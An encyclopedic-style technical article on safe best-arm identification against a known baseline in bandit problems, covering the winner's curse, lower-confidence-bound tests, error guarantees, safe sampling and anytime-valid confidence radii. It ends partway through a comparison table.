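# Safe best-arm identification with a known baseline

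## The problem of replacing an option whose performance is known

Safe best-arm identification with a known baseline is a problem in sequential statistics. A decision-maker already uses an option whose average result is known, and can learn how good several new options are only through noisy trials. The task is to try the new options one sample at a time and switch to one only when the evidence shows that it is better than the current one. Otherwise, the decision-maker keeps the current option.

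Li and Cheung (2025), in *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, give the example of a firm that has run the same campaign for years and wants to know whether any of several new campaigns is more effective. The firm knows the old campaign's average return from its long record, but has no record for the new campaigns. In drug screening, the known number may instead be a minimum standard. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, describe researchers who must decide whether any of several candidate drugs is effective enough to justify the cost of further development. The mathematics is the same in both cases. People who run online experiments on web pages or software call this setting "champion-challenger" testing. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, contrast it with "pick-the-best" testing, where there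 is no existing default.

Comparing options against a fixed number has practical advantages over looking for the best one. In *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback*, Kano, Honda and colleagues (2017) point out that a shop gains nothing by promoting its best-selling item if even that item sells too rarely to cover the cost of the promotion. They also note that when two items sell almost equally well, finding the better one can take a great many trials and earn very little.

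### Arms, means and noise

The vocabulary comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each new option is an arm, there are K of them, and taking one sample from an arm ("pulling" it) gives one random reward: a patient's improvement, a visitor's purchase, a program's score on a test. Arm a has a true mean μₐ, the average reward it would give over endlessly many pulls. The decision-maker never sees μₐ. A single reward equals μₐ plus noise, and after nₐ pulls the decision-maker has the sample average

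μ̂ₐ = (X₁ + … + X_nₐ) / nₐ,

where the X's are the rewards from that arm. The baseline, μ0, is the known mean of the option already in use. An arm is good if μₐ ≥ μ0, and its gap is the distance Δₐ = |μₐ − μ0|. Small gaps make the problem hard, because noise can easily hide them. The formal problem of returning one good arm, or the answer None if there is no good arm, goes by the name 1-identification.

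Some limit on the noise is necessary, since a single freak reward could otherwise swamp any average. The usual assumption is that the noise is 1-sub-Gaussian. In plain words, large errors are about as rare as they would be under a bell curve with standard deviation 1, or rarer. In symbols, for every real number λ,

E[exp(λ(X − μₐ))] ≤ exp(λ²/2).

What makes this condition useful is its consequence for averages. If the samples are independent and their number n is fixed in advance, the probability that the sample average exceeds the true mean by ε or more is at most exp(−nε²/2). With 25 samples and ε = 0.5 that comes to about 4.4 percent. (For rewards that really are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 the true figure is about 0.6 percent, so the inequality is cautious.)

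The assumption covers more than normally distributed rewards. Any reward that always lies in an interval of length 2 satisfies it, including a yes-or-no outcome counted as 1 or 0. Rewards with a wider but known spread satisfy it after rescaling. Exponentially distributed rewards, such as some waiting times, do not, because very large values occur too often.

### Why the highest average is unsafe

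The obvious method is to sample every arm equally often, pick the arm with the highest average, and adopt it if that average is above the baseline. This method goes wrong even when every average is an unbiased estimate.

Suppose ten arms all have true means equal to a baseline of 0, and the decision-maker takes 25 samples from each. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, each sample average has standard deviation 1/√25 = 0.2. The largest of ten independent standard normal variables is 1.54 on average, so the highest sample average will be about 1.54 × 0.2 ≈ 0.31. The chance that at least one sample average exceeds the baseline is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. The decision-maker will therefore nearly always switch, expecting an improvement of about 0.31 when the true improvement is 0.

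In this case, the only loss from switching is the effort it takes. But if all ten true means are −0.05, the rule still switches 99.4 percent of the time, and the new option is worse than the baseline. Using the usual 5 percent cutoff for a single comparison, which is 0.33 here, doesn't solve the problem. When all ten arms equal the baseline, at least one will pass that cutoff about 40 percent of the time.

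The reason is that an arm can come first by being good or by being lucky, and choosing the maximum favors luck. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect one of its names; "winner's curse" is the other. Formally it follows from Jensen's inequality, which for the maximum of several random quantities gives

E[max μ̂ₐ] ≥ max μₐ.

More data shrinks the bias, but slowly. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) shows that, among K equally good options, the expected excess in the leader's total score grows in proportion to √n, where n is the number of samples per option. The excess in its average therefore falls as 1/√n, so four times as many samples only halve the bias. Reducing the bias in the ten-arm case from 0.31 to below 0.05 would take about 950 samples from each arm.

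Differences between the true means also help. De la Pena and colleagues prove that the winner's expected excess over the best true mean is never larger with unequal means than with equal ones. But the problem fades more slowly than the first published figures suggested. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports a simulation with three alternatives, in which the expected disappointment (the estimate minus the true value of the chosen alternative) is 0.85 when all three true values are equal. It is still 0.54 when neighboring true values are 1.0 apart, which is one standard deviation of the errors. The original article gave 0.22 for that case.

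We should also expect near-ties in practice. Berman and colleagues observe that a default that has already been heavily optimized is hard to improve on, so most challengers will have no effect. The usual case is therefore close to the worst case for selection bias.

With unequal means it matters what one measures the error against. Berman and colleagues distinguish the estimate's excess over the selected arm's own true mean (the "selective" winner's curse) from its excess over the best arm's true mean (the "global" one). The difference between them is the regret, the amount lost by not having selected the best arm:

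selective excess − global excess = regret.

Take two arms with true means 0.5 and 0.3 and 25 samples from each. The worse arm has the higher sample average about 24 percent of the time. The higher average is about 0.54 in expectation, only 0.04 above the best true mean. But the selected arm's true mean is about 0.45 in expectation, so a decision-maker who adopts it should expect it to fall short of its sample average by about 0.09. Of that shortfall, 0.05 is regret from sometimes selecting the worse arm. For someone replacing a working option, the selected arm's true mean is the one to compare with the baseline, since that is the performance they will get.

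### Subtracting a margin

The remedy is to subtract from an arm's sample average a margin for uncertainty, the confidence radius, which shrinks as the arm gets more samples. The result is the arm's lower confidence bound (LCB), a value that the true mean very probably exceeds. Under the LCB test, the decision-maker may recommend an arm only if its LCB is above the baseline, and until then either keeps sampling or keeps the baseline. If the decision-maker checks the ten equal arms only once, after 25 samples each, a margin of about 0.51 would limit the chance that any of them passes to 5 percent. Checking after every sample requires a wider margin, with a formula that accounts for all the checks.

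Estimating how much luck inflates the winner and subtracting that amount can correct the bias, but it does not by itself prevent mistaken replacements. An estimate can be right on average and still land above the baseline about half the time for an arm that is no better than the baseline. Berman and colleagues add that the common corrections make estimates more variable, in some champion-challenger tests so much that testers can no longer say with confidence whether the winner is worth deploying.

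The sample average of an arm that passes the LCB test is still biased, because passing a threshold is a form of selection. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes how experiments selected this way show inflated effects, with more inflation when the data are noisier or the true effect is smaller. There is strong evidence that an arm that passes is better than the baseline, but the size of the improvement is less certain, and the sample average tends to overstate it.

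### The running example

The examples from here on use five arms, a baseline of 0, Gaussian rewards with standard deviation 1, and an error level δ of 0.05. The error level is the largest probability of a wrong final answer that the decision-maker will accept. The last column gives the chance that an arm's average over 25 samples is above the baseline.

| Arm | True mean | Gap | Good arm? | Chance of an average above 0 |
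|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 99.4% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | yes | 93.3% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | yes, exactly at the baseline | 50% |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | no | 15.9% |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | no | 0.6% |

The decision-maker sees only the arm's number from the first four columns. Arms 1 and 2 are worth switching to. Arm 4 is the most likely source of a harmful mistake, because it looks better than the baseline about one time in six.

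The example deliberately includes arm 3, whose mean equals μ0. It counts as a good arm because the definition requires only a mean of at least μ0, so recommending it would not be an error. But no number of samples can correctly show that it is better than the baseline, since its LCB can rise above 0 only if the bound fails by exceeding the true mean. Almost all sampling of arm 3 is therefore wasted, and a procedure that had to determine the status of every arm might never finish.

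Such an arm also causes trouble in theory, because formulas for the number of samples often have squared gaps in the denominator. Li and Cheung note that the bound Kano and colleagues proved for their algorithm becomes infinite if any arm is exactly at the threshold, even when another arm is clearly above it. Li and Cheung's own model allows arms like arm 3 and excludes only cases in which the best arm's mean equals the baseline. It covers the running example, whose best mean is 0.5, but not the ten equal arms.

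### The three parts of a procedure

Any procedure for this problem consists of a sampling rule, a stopping rule and a recommendation rule, which Li and Cheung write as a triple (π, τ, â). The sampling rule π picks the next arm to pull, using only the arms and rewards so far and possibly a random draw. The stopping rule decides after each sample whether to end the test, also using only what has been observed so far, and τ is the number of samples taken when the test ends. The recommendation rule then uses the data to choose an answer â, which is either one of the K arms or None. The definition allows τ to be infinite, so one has to prove that a given procedure stops.

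A simple procedure for the running example would pull arms 1 to 5 in turn, repeatedly. It would stop and return an arm as soon as that arm's LCB was above 0, or stop and return None as soon as every arm's upper confidence bound (UCB, the average plus the margin) was below 0. One could then keep the stopping and return rules but replace the fixed rotation with a rule that always pulls the arm with the highest UCB, which would soon sample arms 4 and 5 only rarely.

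Researchers rely on this separation. Jamieson and Nowak's *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting* reviews a literature that goes back to the 1950s and finds that its many algorithms use just three general sampling strategies. It also describes a stopping condition that can be used with any of them. Kano and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the next arm, using the same test for declaring an arm good in each case. Their proof that wrong answers are rare does not depend on which one is used, so the choice of sampling rule mainly affects how long the test takes.

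Each part also biases the sample averages differently. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) separates the three effects. A sampling rule that favors arms with high rewards biases averages downward, because an arm with an unlucky start gets few further pulls to correct its low average, while an arm with a lucky start gets more pulls, which bring its average back toward its true mean. Choosing the arm with the highest average biases the chosen arm's average upward, as in the ten-arm case.

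Stopping when results are good also inflates the average, even with a single arm. Suppose an arm pays 1 or 0 with equal probability and the experimenter stops at the first 1. The average is then one divided by the number of pulls, and its expected value is about 0.69, against a true mean of 0.5. An LCB test also stops when an arm's results are high enough. When all three effects are present, the net bias can be positive or negative, and Shin and colleagues prove that it is positive for lil'UCB, a well-known best-arm algorithm. According to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, clinical trials that drop the weaker treatments partway through overestimate, on average, the effects of the treatments that continue and underestimate the effects of those dropped.

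## What the guarantee promises and what it leaves out

The LCB test limits how often a decision-maker replaces a working option with a worse one. Stated exactly, for every possible set of true means,

P(the procedure stops and recommends an arm whose mean is below μ0) ≤ δ.

The safety guarantee limits the probability of a harmful switch over the whole run, however long it lasts and however often the decision-maker looks at the data. This probability treats the means as fixed and only the noise and any random choices the procedure makes as varying. With δ = 0.05, if someone repeated the same test on the same arms many times, at most one run in twenty would include a harmful switch. The chance that an arm which has just passed is good may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how common good arms are.

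Safety alone is easy to achieve. A decision-maker who keeps the baseline without sampling never makes a harmful switch, so this procedure is safe at every δ but useless. Sampling forever is just as safe. Ignoring the data, recommending a random arm with probability δ, and otherwise keeping the baseline is also safe at level δ, because it switches with probability at most δ.

Some algorithms offer only this one-sided protection. Li and Cheung discuss one by Katz-Samuels and Jamieson that never stops by itself and keeps a growing list of arms judged to be above the baseline. The probability that a bad arm ever enters the list is below 10δ, so a user who wants a 5 percent limit has to run the algorithm with δ = 0.005. The user can turn it into a test by stopping when the first arm enters the list. But if no arm is good, the list may stay empty forever, and the user never gets the answer None.

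### Requiring a correct answer

The usual definition therefore also requires the procedure to stop and to be right when it answers None. A procedure is δ-correct if, for every set of means it has to handle,

P(τ < ∞ and â is a correct answer) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the best arm is above the baseline, every arm with μₐ ≥ μ0 is a correct answer and the answer None is wrong. If all arms are below the baseline, None is the only correct answer. The literature calls a procedure δ-PAC, for "probably approximately correct", if it stops and gives a correct answer with probability at least 1 − δ. In the running example, arms 1, 2 and 3 are correct answers. Recommending arm 4 or 5, answering None and never stopping are all errors, and their total probability may be at most 5 percent.

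None is a claim about all K arms, while a recommendation is a claim about one. The two kinds of mistake are also rarely equally harmful. Yang, Ramdas and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control*, note that a company may prefer wrongly keeping its default to wrongly replacing it, because rolling out a new option to a whole system can be expensive. δ-correctness uses one δ for both mistakes, but a decision-maker who cares more about harmful switches can set a stricter level for recommendations than for None.

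δ-correctness still allows very long runs. If a procedure never stops with probability 0.001, it can be δ-correct at δ = 0.05, but its expected number of samples is infinite. Li and Cheung construct a case with two arms, in which arm 1 is above the baseline and arm 2 pays exactly the baseline every time. With some positive probability, arm 1 starts so badly that the algorithm discards it and pulls arm 2 forever, as can happen with several published algorithms.

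To exclude this, Li and Cheung also require that, for every Δ > 0, the expected number of samples has a single finite upper limit across all problems whose best arm is at least Δ above or below the baseline. Their 2025 paper calls a procedure that meets both conditions (Δ, δ)-PAC, and their 2026 paper calls it Strong δ-PAC. The running example belongs to the class with Δ = 0.5, since its best arm has mean 0.5. The limit must hold whatever the means of the other arms, so a procedure also fails if its expected number of samples grows without bound as one of them approaches the baseline.

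### Arms at the baseline

Arm 3 only equals the baseline, so counting it as a correct answer is reasonable if switching has no downside. Otherwise, switching to it leaves the decision-maker worse off. Yang and colleagues address this by choosing a minimum improvement ε. Their null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to refute, is that no arm beats the default by more than ε. With a known baseline, this means testing the arms against μ0 + ε. With ε = 0.1 in the running example, arm 3 becomes a bad arm, and the gaps of arms 1 and 2 shrink to 0.4 and 0.2, which makes both harder to certify.

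Li and Cheung's model excludes problems whose best arm exactly equals the baseline, and no δ-correct procedure can handle them. The earlier example of ten equal arms, with Gaussian rewards and every mean at μ0, shows why. If all the means were lower by a tiny amount ε, the only correct answer would be None, so a δ-correct procedure would recommend an arm with probability at most δ. If they were all higher by ε, the answer None would be wrong, so the procedure would give it with probability at most δ.

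Over any fixed number of samples, the data in these two cases become indistinguishable from the data at the boundary as ε shrinks. At the boundary, the procedure therefore also recommends an arm with probability at most δ and answers None with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is 90 percent for δ = 0.05, it never stops.

The decision-maker can set a maximum number of samples and keep the baseline if the limit is reached without a recommendation. The safety statement still holds, because stopping early can only remove recommendations. However, the procedure is no longer fully δ-correct, and "keep the baseline" can now mean either that the data show every arm is below the baseline or that there are too few data to tell. A record of which case occurred is useful to anyone who might test the same arms again.

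Huang, Hou and Tan (2026), in *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*, treat the inconclusive outcome as an answer with its own budget. Their task is to find the best of K arms, with no baseline, and the learner may decline to answer. The probability of a wrong recommendation may be at most δ, and the probability of abstaining at most α. These probabilities are averages over a known bell-shaped distribution from which the true means come, so they don't hold for each set of means separately. Up to constant factors, the smallest possible expected number of samples is proportional to

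[1 + log((α + δ)/δ)] / (α + δ)

when both budgets are small. For δ = 0.001, this expression is 1,000 if abstaining is forbidden and about 97 if the learner may abstain 5 percent of the time. Most of the cost comes from rare problems in which the two best arms are nearly tied, and those are the ones the learner gives up on. Arms very close to a baseline cause the same difficulty.

Their algorithm also shows that a limit on average error can guarantee little about a single recommendation. When it gives up on a problem, it recommends its current candidate with probability δ/(α + δ), or about 2 percent here, and otherwise abstains. This uses up some of the permitted error on an arm that has not passed the final check. Under the LCB test, by contrast, every recommended arm has passed.

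### The share of recommendations that are wrong

δ limits the errors in one test. An organization that runs many tests may care more about a different number: of all the switches it makes, how many are mistakes?

Suppose a team runs 100 projects, each with its own set of arms, and 90 have no good arm while the other 10 have one each. With δ = 0.05, the tests may produce up to 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false recommendations on average. If they find the good arm in 95 percent of the other 10 projects, they also produce 9.5 true ones. Up to 4.5 of the 14 recommendations, about a third, would then be wrong, even though every test meets its 5 percent limit.

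If p is the proportion of projects with a good arm, the share of wrong recommendations in this calculation is

δ(1 − p) / [δ(1 − p) + (1 − δ)p].

| Projects with a good arm | Wrong share at δ = 0.05 | Wrong share at δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 32% | 4% |
| 1% | 84% | 33% |

The share depends heavily on p, which the decision-maker usually doesn't know. It is likely to be small for an option that people have spent years improving.

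Yang and colleagues argue that companies running hundreds or thousands of tests a year would find it too strict to limit the probability of even one false recommendation. In the 90 projects without a good arm, that probability is 99 percent if each test has a 5 percent chance of a false recommendation. They instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of recommendations that are false, or a close variant, which is the expected number of false recommendations divided by the expected number of all recommendations (as in the calculation above).

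Yang and colleagues' method runs a bandit test for each project and uses a separate procedure to set each test's error level from the results of earlier tests. Standard results on false discovery rates assume independent tests, so they do not directly cover this dependence. Yang and colleagues prove that their method still controls the false discovery rate at any point in the sequence. Someone running a single test does not need this method, but should still consider p before treating a recommendation at δ = 0.05 as nearly certain.

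### Why the actual error is usually smaller than δ

The 4.5 false recommendations are an upper limit. Several kinds of slack usually keep the real number well below it.

Some of the slack comes from how the proofs add up probabilities. Kano and colleagues bound the error by adding the probabilities of failure at every sample size. If the bound fails after 40 samples, it will often fail after 41 too, and the sum counts both failures. Their calculation also divides δ among all K arms and reserves part of it for wrongly rejecting good arms. Adding only the terms that can lead to a harmful recommendation gives at most about 0.41δ, or 2.1 percent for δ = 0.05, even without correcting for the double counting. In the running example, only arms 4 and 5 can cause a harmful switch, which lowers the limit to about 0.8 percent.

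The proof for the algorithm in Li and Cheung's 2025 paper leaves slack too. When there is a good arm, the error terms add up to

(π²/6)(δ/3 + δ/5) ≈ 0.88δ,

and when there is none, only the δ/5 term remains, which gives 0.33δ. With that algorithm, the 90 projects without a good arm would produce at most about 1.5 false recommendations instead of 4.5, and the wrong share would be at most about 13 percent.

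The actual error is lower still for three other reasons. The inequality for sub-Gaussian noise is conservative when the noise is Gaussian. The limit must also hold for arms barely below the baseline, while arms far below it are much less likely to pass by chance. And in many runs the procedure recommends a good arm before the bad arms have had many chances to pass.

The error probability can exceed δ if the noise has heavier tails than assumed or the baseline is wrong.

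### Safe recommendations and safe sampling

All the definitions so far concern the final answer. A procedure can meet every one of them and still pull arm 5 of the running example 200 times, losing an expected 100 units of reward compared with the baseline. That loss hardly matters when the options are simulated, but it does in a clinical trial, where each pull assigns a treatment to a patient. *Pure Exploration Beyond Reward Feedback* (2025) notes that safety constraints in this literature can apply to the exploration phase or to the recommendation, and the two require different methods.

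The strictest form of safe sampling requires every trial to be safe. This is impossible with unrelated arms and no prior knowledge, because nobody can show that an arm's mean is above the safety threshold before pulling it, and the first pull may already be unsafe. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, make the same point about their own setting and add two assumptions to get around it. The learner knows a baseline arm and a lower limit on its expected reward, and the safety threshold lies somewhat below that limit. The gap between the limit and the threshold is how much expected reward the learner can give up on any one trial.

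The learner then mixes a little of a new option into the baseline. Expected rewards in the model are linear, so a mixture's expected reward is the weighted average of its components' expected rewards. Results from safe mixtures therefore provide information about options the learner can't yet try in full. As the evidence improves, the learner can identify more options as safe.

The safety limit weakens the signal from a new option. Suppose a trial may fall at most 0.1 below the baseline, and a new option could be as much as 2 below it. The new option can then make up only 5 percent of a mixture with the baseline. Its effect on the reward shrinks to a twentieth while the noise stays the same, so learning its mean to a given precision takes 20² = 400 times as many samples as pulling it at full strength. The share is smallest at the start and can rise once the data rule out the worst possibilities.

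*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies a trial of several drugs with adjustable doses. The goal is to find the drug with the largest effect at its highest safe dose, while keeping the probability of ever giving an unsafe dose to at most δ. The experimenter knows one safe starting dose for each drug. In the main model, the benefit and the side effects are proportional to the dose. The algorithm samples each remaining drug at the highest dose it can show to be safe, uses the results to raise that dose, and drops drugs that can no longer be the best.

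Their lower bound on the number of samples shows what safety adds. Write rᵢ for drug i's benefit divided by its side effect at the same dose, r* for that ratio in the best drug, and Δᵢ for the difference between the two drugs' largest safe benefits. When no other cap limits the dose, each inferior drug contributes an amount proportional to

(1 + r*² + rᵢ²) / Δᵢ².

The 1 accounts for the measurements ordinarily needed to tell two options apart, and the other two terms account for those needed to learn where the safety limits lie. With r* = 2 and rᵢ = 1, the numerator is 6, six times what it would be without those two terms. The bound applies even to an experimenter who may use any safe dose from the start. For responses that rise with the dose but not in proportion to it, Wang and colleagues assume that benefits and side effects can't change too abruptly, and they let the experimenter go slightly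 over the safety limit.

Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023), in *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, measure how many extra samples safety requires in a simulation with four arms. Again the learner can pull an arm at partial strength, and knows a strength at which every arm is safe, here 20 percent. The safe algorithm starts at that strength and raises each arm to the highest level its estimates support. Over ten runs, it needed an average of 4,254 samples, while the ordinary version needed 1,915. None of the safe algorithm's pulls were unsafe, compared with 93.5 percent of the ordinary version's. Ten runs is a small number, and the problem is deliberately difficult because the most informative arm is safe only up to half strength. The safe algorithm needed about 2.2 times as many samples here, but that ratio could be much lower or higher on other problems.

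A weaker requirement applies to the running total. In Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), *Conservative Bandits*, a company is willing to lose at most 10 percent of its usual revenue at any point while it experiments. If A₁, …, Aₜ are the options it uses in the first t rounds and ρ is the loss it tolerates, the condition is

μ_A₁ + … + μ_Aₜ ≥ (1 − ρ) μ0 t for every t.

Meeting this condition doesn't require any link between the arms. It requires only knowing the baseline and the worst mean an arm can have, which is 0 in their model. Each use of the baseline earns ρμ0 more than the condition demands, and the company can use this surplus for experiments. With μ0 = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, a baseline round adds 0.05 to the surplus, while a round with an unknown arm may use up 0.45. The company therefore needs nine baseline rounds for each experimental round. The test needs as many informative samples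 as before, but collecting them at this rate takes ten times as long. Sampling speeds up once the data show that an arm earns at least 90 percent of the baseline, since the company can then use that arm freely.

Wu and colleagues aim for a high total reward rather than a final recommendation, so they measure the reward lost compared with always using the best option. Saving up the entire surplus before experimenting can multiply that loss by a factor of order 1/(ρμ0), which is 20 in this example. Their algorithm alternates between saving and experimenting, which adds only an amount of order K/(ρμ0) to the loss, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that some added loss of this order is unavoidable in the worst case. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) includes a variant that loosens the condition further by applying it only at preset checkpoints, such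 as a manager's review every few days.

The word "conservative" does not reliably indicate which requirement a paper uses. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the reward in every round to reach a set fraction of the baseline's. Khezeli and Bitar point out that meeting the requirement in every trial implies meeting it for the running total, if the thresholds match and the failure probabilities of all the trials add up to at most δ. The reverse is false, because the running total can meet its threshold even when one trial goes very badly. That may be acceptable for a company's revenue, since money earned last week can cover a loss today, but it is much harder to justify in medicine, where one patient's recovery does not make up for harm to the next.

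## Why the lower-confidence-bound test is safe

The LCB test keeps the probability of a harmful switch below δ only if its confidence radius is wide enough. The necessary width depends on the number of arms and how often the decision-maker looks at the data. The simplest case has one arm and one look.

### One arm and one look

Suppose the decision-maker chooses n in advance, pulls the arm n times and then computes the LCB once. Write Sₙ for the total noise, (X₁ − μ) + … + (Xₙ − μ). For any λ > 0, the sample average exceeds the true mean by ε or more exactly when exp(λSₙ) is at least exp(λnε). Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its own mean. Together with the sub-Gaussian condition, it gives

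P(μ̂ₙ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ E[exp(λSₙ)] / exp(λnε) ≤ exp(nλ²/2 − nλε).

The choice λ = ε makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives the limit exp(−nε²/2) mentioned earlier. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the fixed-sample radius

U(n) = √(2 log(1/δ) / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. For δ = 0.05 and n = 100 the radius is 0.245. An LCB computed this way lies above the true mean at most 5 percent of the time.

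### What repeated looks do

This radius stops being safe once the decision-maker checks several times and may act on any of the checks. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's finding that testing a trial's accumulating data ten times, each time at the 5 percent level, raised the overall false-positive rate to nearly 20 percent. Ten independent tests would have raised it to 40 percent, but successive tests share most of their data, so their errors tend to coincide.

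McPherson also found that testing at the 1.07 percent level at each of the ten looks brings the overall rate back to 5 percent. For a two-sided test on normally distributed averages, this raises the cutoff from 1.96 to about 2.55 standard errors. The correction suits a trial with a fixed schedule, and McPherson emphasized that the protocol should state the number and timing of the looks. A bandit procedure, however, usually checks after every sample and has no scheduled last look.

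Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, set out the two guarantees side by side. For a lower bound, the fixed-sample guarantee is

for every n, P(μ̂ₙ − U(n) ≤ μ) ≥ 1 − δ,

while the anytime-valid guarantee is

P(μ̂ₙ − U(n) ≤ μ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

The only change is that "for every n" has moved inside the probability. In the first version, the interval can fail in 5 percent of runs at each sample size, and the runs that fail can differ between sample sizes. In the second, at least 95 percent of runs have no failure at any sample size. Statisticians call a sequence of intervals with this property a confidence sequence.

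### Dividing δ over arms and sample sizes

The simplest repair uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The decision-maker gives each possible check a share of δ, with the shares adding up to at most δ. There are infinitely many possible checks, so the shares have to shrink as n grows.

Kano and colleagues give the nth check of each arm the share δ/(4Kn²). Using this share in place of δ in the fixed-sample radius gives, for Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1,

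U(n) = √(2 log(4Kn²/δ) / n).

The probability that an arm's LCB is ever above its true mean is then at most

Σₙ δ/(4Kn²) = (δ/4K)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (δ/4K)(π²/6) ≈ 0.41 δ/K.

Over K arms, this adds up to the 0.41δ from the previous section. The upper bounds can fail with the same probability, so the total is 0.82δ, which leaves 0.18δ unused. In the running example, with K = 5 and δ = 0.05, the first check of an arm has a share of 0.25 percent, the second 0.06 percent and the tenth 0.0025 percent. The shares for one arm's lower bounds add up to 0.41 percent.

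The shares could shrink in other ways, as long as their sum is finite. Shares proportional to 1/n would not work, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Very small shares do not widen the radius much, because it depends only on the square root of their logarithm. At n = 1,000, the share of a single check is one part in 400 million, yet the radius is only about 2.6 times the fixed-sample radius for one arm and one look.

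### Grouping sample sizes into doubling blocks

The division above is wasteful because it counts the same failure at many neighboring sample sizes. Kano and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and note that a bound without this waste can perform considerably better in practice.

The improvement comes from a maximal inequality. For sub-Gaussian noise and any x > 0,

P(Sₜ ≥ x for some t ≤ n) ≤ exp(−x²/(2n)).

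The right-hand side is the same as for a single check at time n, so checking the total noise after every sample does not weaken the bound, provided that the threshold x stays the same throughout. The inequality holds because exp(λSₜ) is a submartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, is never below its current value. For such a process, the Markov argument used above for one time also applies to the highest value up to that time.

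A single fixed threshold can't serve forever, so Li and Cheung use a new one each time the number of samples doubles. Sample sizes 1 and 2 form block 1, sizes 3 and 4 form block 2, sizes 5 to 8 form block 3, and so on. A check in block k uses the threshold for n = 2ᵏ, which gives the radius

U(n, δ) = √(2 · 2ᵏ · log(2k²/δ)) / n.

By the maximal inequality, the upper or lower bound fails somewhere in block k with probability at most δ/(2k²) + δ/(2k²) = δ/k². Over all blocks this adds up to π²δ/6, or about 1.64δ. To bring the total down to δ, one must either start from a smaller δ or put π²/6 inside the logarithm, as Li and Cheung also suggest. For K arms, δ/K replaces δ.

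Ten thousand samples fit into 14 blocks, so δ now has to cover 14 shares instead of 10,000. Since k is about log₂ n, the log n² in the earlier radius becomes log (log n)², apart from constants. This is why bounds of this kind contain a log log n term.

The threshold jumps at the start of each block because it is set for a sample size almost twice the current one. With five arms and a total error of 0.05, the radius is 0.39 after 128 samples and 0.55 after 129. If the arm's mean is constant, the decision-maker can ignore the jump and keep the highest LCB so far. All the bounds hold simultaneously, so the highest is as reliable as the latest.

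Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, reduce the waste by letting the threshold rise in a straight line within each block. They start from the fact that, for any fixed λ > 0,

P(Sₙ ≥ log(1/δ)/λ + λn/2 for some n) ≤ δ.

To see why, consider the process exp(λSₙ − λ²n/2). It starts at 1, and its expected next value is never above its current value. Ville's inequality states that such a process, if it never goes negative, ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. One straight line is therefore valid for all time, but it makes a poor confidence bound. Dividing it by n gives a radius of log(1/δ)/(λn) + λ/2, which never falls below λ/2 however many samples there are. Howard and colleagues use a steep line for early blocks and flatter ones later, divide δ among the blocks, and cover the joined pieces with one smooth curve. For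 a single arm, this gives the two-sided radius

U(n) = 1.7 √((log log(2n) + 0.72 log(10.4/δ)) / n).

### The law of the iterated logarithm

No cleverer division of δ can remove the log log n. Jamieson and Nowak state the reason, the law of the iterated logarithm, for standard normal noise:

lim sup |Sₙ| / √(2n log log n) = 1 with probability 1.

The total noise comes close to √(2n log log n) infinitely often, but exceeds it by any fixed percentage only finitely often. Dividing by n gives the corresponding result for averages. If a radius is smaller than 0.99 √(2 log log n / n) from some point on, then with probability 1 the sample average will differ from the true mean by more than the radius infinitely often, and the anytime-valid guarantee fails. The same is true of any radius of the form c/√n, including the fixed-sample radius, because log log n eventually exceeds every constant.

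That can take a very long time because log log n grows slowly. It is 1.5 at n = 100, 2.2 at n = 10,000 and 3.0 at n = 1 billion. The law fixes the leading constant at √2 ≈ 1.41, compared with 1.7 in the radius of Howard and colleagues. Shorter blocks can bring 1.7 arbitrarily close to √2, but δ is then split among more blocks, so the constant added to log log n grows.

The bound used by lil'UCB, as Jamieson and Nowak restate it, shows this trade-off. Rescaled to noise of standard deviation 1, its radius is

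(1 + √ε) √(2(1 + ε) log(log((1 + ε)n)/δ′) / n),

and it fails with probability at most

(2(2 + ε)/ε) · (δ′/log(1 + ε))^(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.01, the leading constant is 1.56, quite close to the limit. But to keep the failure probability at 0.01 per arm, δ′ has to be about 0.0000003.

The law concerns unlimited sampling, so a decision-maker who is sure to stop by a known point can use tighter bounds. Mathis and Waudby-Smith construct bounds that hold from a starting size m up to a chosen multiple of m. One has radius c/√n, where c depends on the length of that window. If the window shrinks to the single size m, this bound becomes the ordinary large-sample confidence interval. These bounds are approximations that become accurate as m grows, so they lack the exact guarantee of the other radii.

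### The radii compared

The table uses δ = 0.05. In every row except the first, the radius is set so that the upper and lower bounds for all five arms in the running example have a total error probability of at most δ.

| Radius | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, one arm, lower bound only | 0.245 | 0.077 | 0.024 |
| One look, five arms | 0.326 | 0.103 | 0.033 |
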